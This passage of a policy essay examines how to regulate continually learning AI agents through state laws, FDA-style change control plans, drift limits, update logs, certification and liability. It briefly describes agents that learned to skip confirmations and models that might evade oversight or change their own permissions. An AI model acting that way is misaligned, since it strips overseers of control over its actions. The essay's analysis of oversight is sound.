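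The Act requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This duty would apply to an internal learner only if the learner were dangerous on a very large scale.

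SB 53 covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Training a 27-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $2.4\times10^{24}$ operations, or 2.4% of the threshold. A private copy that learned from a million tokens a day would add only about $6\times10^{19}$ operations a year, however expert it became. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) therefore expects computing thresholds to become worse at identifying the models worth regulating. He adds that regulating companies instead of models would not fully solve the problem, because such laws focus on what a company does while developing a model, and the important changes may come later.

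New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely after amendments in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Faster reporting helps once a learning agent has caused serious harm, but the requirement does not cover ordinary drift because it does not count as an incident.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. With a yearly schedule, nobody has to decide which of 365 nightly updates calls for an audit, but an agent can go wrong unnoticed for up to a year. A better rule for learning agents would require a new assessment on a fixed date or after a set amount of measured change, whichever comes first.

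### Approving changes in advance, as with medical devices

American medical-device law has a working procedure for software that its maker expects to change. For example, the maker of AI software that finds fractures in X-rays normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and may need new permission after a significant change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker make the changes specified in the plan without applying again for each one.

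The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes a three-part plan. The maker first lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners. It then writes a protocol for each change that covers which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what score the new version must reach, and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

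The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the maker of the fracture software promises in the plan that any new version will find at least 92% of fractures in a fixed set of images, it can release a version that finds 94% but not one that finds 90%. If the FDA has authorised the software only for adults, the maker has to apply again before using it on children. A significant change to the plan itself also needs the FDA's approval, since otherwise the maker could lower the 92% whenever a new version fell short.

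Makers were using such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later changes. Only a minority of FDA-authorised AI devices have such a plan. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions that adapt to a particular hospital. But the typical plan covers retraining that the maker carries out itself, which is closer to frequent fine-tuning than to continual learning.

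A plan for an office agent might look like this:

| What the agent learns | Condition for keeping the change |
|---|---|
| File names, templates and the firm's writing style | It passes automatic tests |
| To write shorter reports | On a fixed set of cases, it still mentions at least 98% of serious doubts |
| When to ask for confirmation | It may ask more often, but asking less often needs a person's approval |
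| To run payroll or rank job applicants | New assessment before it starts |

The hardest part to transfer is the test of success. Doctors can usually agree whether an X-ray shows a fracture, so the maker can collect images with known answers. It is much harder to agree on what counts as a good business plan or a tactful email. An office agent also has no single purpose, so a list of everything it might properly learn would be either endless or vague. Its users respond to what it does, which changes the material it learns from, whereas software that reads X-rays does not change the patient's bones. Someone may also deliberately teach the agent to misbehave.

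A device maker has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, but no authority approves general office agents before sale, and the EU's nearest equivalent lets most providers assess their own plans. A device maker that releases three new versions a year can also test each one far more carefully than a company that updates thousands of agents every night.

A plan would therefore work better for a few dangerous actions than for the agent as a whole. A company could promise that, whatever its agent learns about programming or writing, it will never become more likely to delete data, send payments or change its own permissions without asking. Tests can show fairly clearly whether the company has kept such a promise, and a customer could write the promise into a contract even where no regulator requires a plan.

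### Drift limits, update logs, separation and certification

Barez proposes four rules for learning systems and acknowledges that none is fully developed. The first would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to be retested if it drifts too far.

A regulator can enforce such a limit only if the test can detect a breach. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. If the law set a limit of five points, a company could exceed it and this test might not detect the breach, while a company that stayed within the limit could fail because of random variation. The law would do better to require each developer to state which tests it uses, the smallest change they can detect, and the result that would make it stop updates. A regulator could then reject tests that were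 too weak. Because testing is expensive, the limit suits shared models better than private copies.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certified bounds could serve as evidence for regulators and support enforceable terms of use for downstream customers. A developer could supply a model with a permitted range for each weight, and a customer that trained the model outside those ranges would breach the contract. An inspector could check this by comparing the weights with their ranges, without reading the customer's conversations. The bounds don't yet work for a whole language model, so this could apply only to small models or added layers.

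Barez's second proposal is to require detailed logs of what a model has learned. For an agent that keeps notes, a log can show each line before and after a change. For a weight update, it can record the time, the sessions the update drew on, the model versions before and after, and the test results, but not a description in words of what the model learned.

Few companies could afford to have people read such logs in full. If 10,000 copies each updated every night, they would produce 3.65 million entries a year. At one minute per entry, reading them would take about 61,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time employees. Software could select unusual entries for people to read, and they could read the rest only after something had gone wrong.

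The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. Companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for learning agents. If an agent's judgement got worse gradually over a year, the company might delete the records of the first bad lessons before anyone discovered the fault.

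Keeping more records would mean keeping customers' conversations. A company can reduce the privacy risk by storing a fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that a program computes from the text. Anyone who still has the conversation can use the fingerprint to prove that it went into an update, but nobody can read the conversation or retrain a model from the fingerprint alone. A sensible rule might require companies to keep fingerprints and test results for several years, and full conversations for a few months with tighter access. After the conversations were deleted, engineers could still trace old faults but might be unable to repair them without also losing useful things the model had learned.

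The third proposal is to separate "stable" components, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn. Nobody can yet divide a language model's weights this way. Learning through notes leaves the weights unchanged, but Liang and colleagues' agents still skipped confirmations, so a stable component doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. A law requiring a particular architecture would be hard to justify on this evidence and could prevent developers from using a better one. Regulators could more easily require that dangerous actions pass a separate check, which the agent can't change by learning.

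Finally, Barez suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, in which regulators could see a model's behaviour in real time. This would reveal sudden changes faster than an annual audit, but it could also let a government agency see what millions of people ask their assistants. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual copies would raise privacy concerns and may be difficult if people run learning models on their own computers.

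A company could instead send the regulator its results on standard tests and the total numbers of refusals, rollbacks and skipped confirmations, and inspectors could ask for more detail when these figures changed. The company would have less opportunity to adjust the figures if embedded assessors produced them. The agent could still change faster than quarterly reports could track, so the assessors would need the power to raise an alarm between reports, which GovAI also recommends.

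Certification might be cheaper if each certificate stated when it expired. Barez wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. A certificate could cover 40 updates or 60 days, whichever came first, and lapse early if the agent gained access to a new system. Developers would have a reason to make their agents change slowly and predictably, because they could renew the certificates less often.

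### Who pays when an agent learns to do harm?

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

With a frozen model, the developer is the natural target of liability, because it understands the model and decides what the model is like. When the model keeps learning in use, the insurance agent gains some control over what it becomes, while most of the expertise stays with the developer. The agent may not even be able to discover a problem. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 10% of one group of clients and 15% of an equally qualified second group. Detecting this difference reliably takes nearly 700 clients from each group. A small business may not see that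 many in years, but the developer could generate that many test cases in an afternoon.

A partner at the law firm Trilegal, writing in Mint, wants users to bear the liability nevertheless. He compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the meter, while households are responsible for their own wiring and appliances. Developers would have to build guardrails that survive the forgetting continual learning causes. Once developers had done everything that could be expected, whoever deployed the model would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable whatever precautions they had taken. He worries that a law firm's model could become expert in loopholes that criminals could use, or that a hospital's model could learn which treatments could kill without being detected.

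Strict liability would make companies think carefully before they let an agent learn from sensitive work. It would also give victims a defendant they can easily identify. But the comparison with electricity leaves out the developer's influence after the sale. The developer chooses the update rule, the rewards and often the tests, while an electricity company has no similar control over a household's wiring. The developer's protection also depends on its guardrails lasting, and the experiments by Bach, Peng and their colleagues give little reason to think that developers can promise this yet. Developers would rarely qualify for the protection if courts demanded proof, but if a reasonable effort were enough, the insurance agent would pay for a fault that neither side knew how to prevent.

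Another answer is to hold the company in the middle, the insurance software company, responsible. It knows that its customers must not discriminate, has enough of them to test for the problem, and chose to put a learning model into this line of work. However, it may not have access to the weights or the developer's safety tests, and it may be too small to pay for a large loss.

Wilf-Townsend does not choose one defendant, but he thinks there is a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately train a model to do something illegal. He points out that some of these users will be hard to find and others will have no money to pay damages. He also expects pressure on regulators to control how developers let their models change. Such rules would place a duty on developers, who have the most expertise, before any harm occurs, but would also restrict some useful learning.

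The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose later, but it can't use this defence if the defect came from software or updates within its control. A developer that hosts a learning agent and can update it would probably have that control, while one that published the agent's weights two years earlier might not. The directive covers injuries to people, damage to their private property and loss of their data. It would not help the insurance clients, who would have to rely on discrimination law.

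Liability could depend on how much control each party has over the learning. The developer would be liable for an update rule that turns ordinary use into illegal discrimination, and the software company for choosing rewards that encouraged it. The insurance agent would be liable for deliberate misuse or for ignoring a clear warning. The clients could recover their whole loss from any one of the companies at fault, which would then divide the cost among themselves.

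A court would need evidence to do this. If the released checkpoint still exists, an expert can give it the same client files as the learned version. If only the learned version discriminates, the fault came from later learning. The expert can then retrain the model without the insurance agent's sessions to see whether the discrimination disappears. These tests require the old checkpoint and the update log, so the party with the most to hide benefits from having kept neither. The EU directive partly addresses this by having courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. For learning agents, legislators could extend that presumption to developers that never kept the records.
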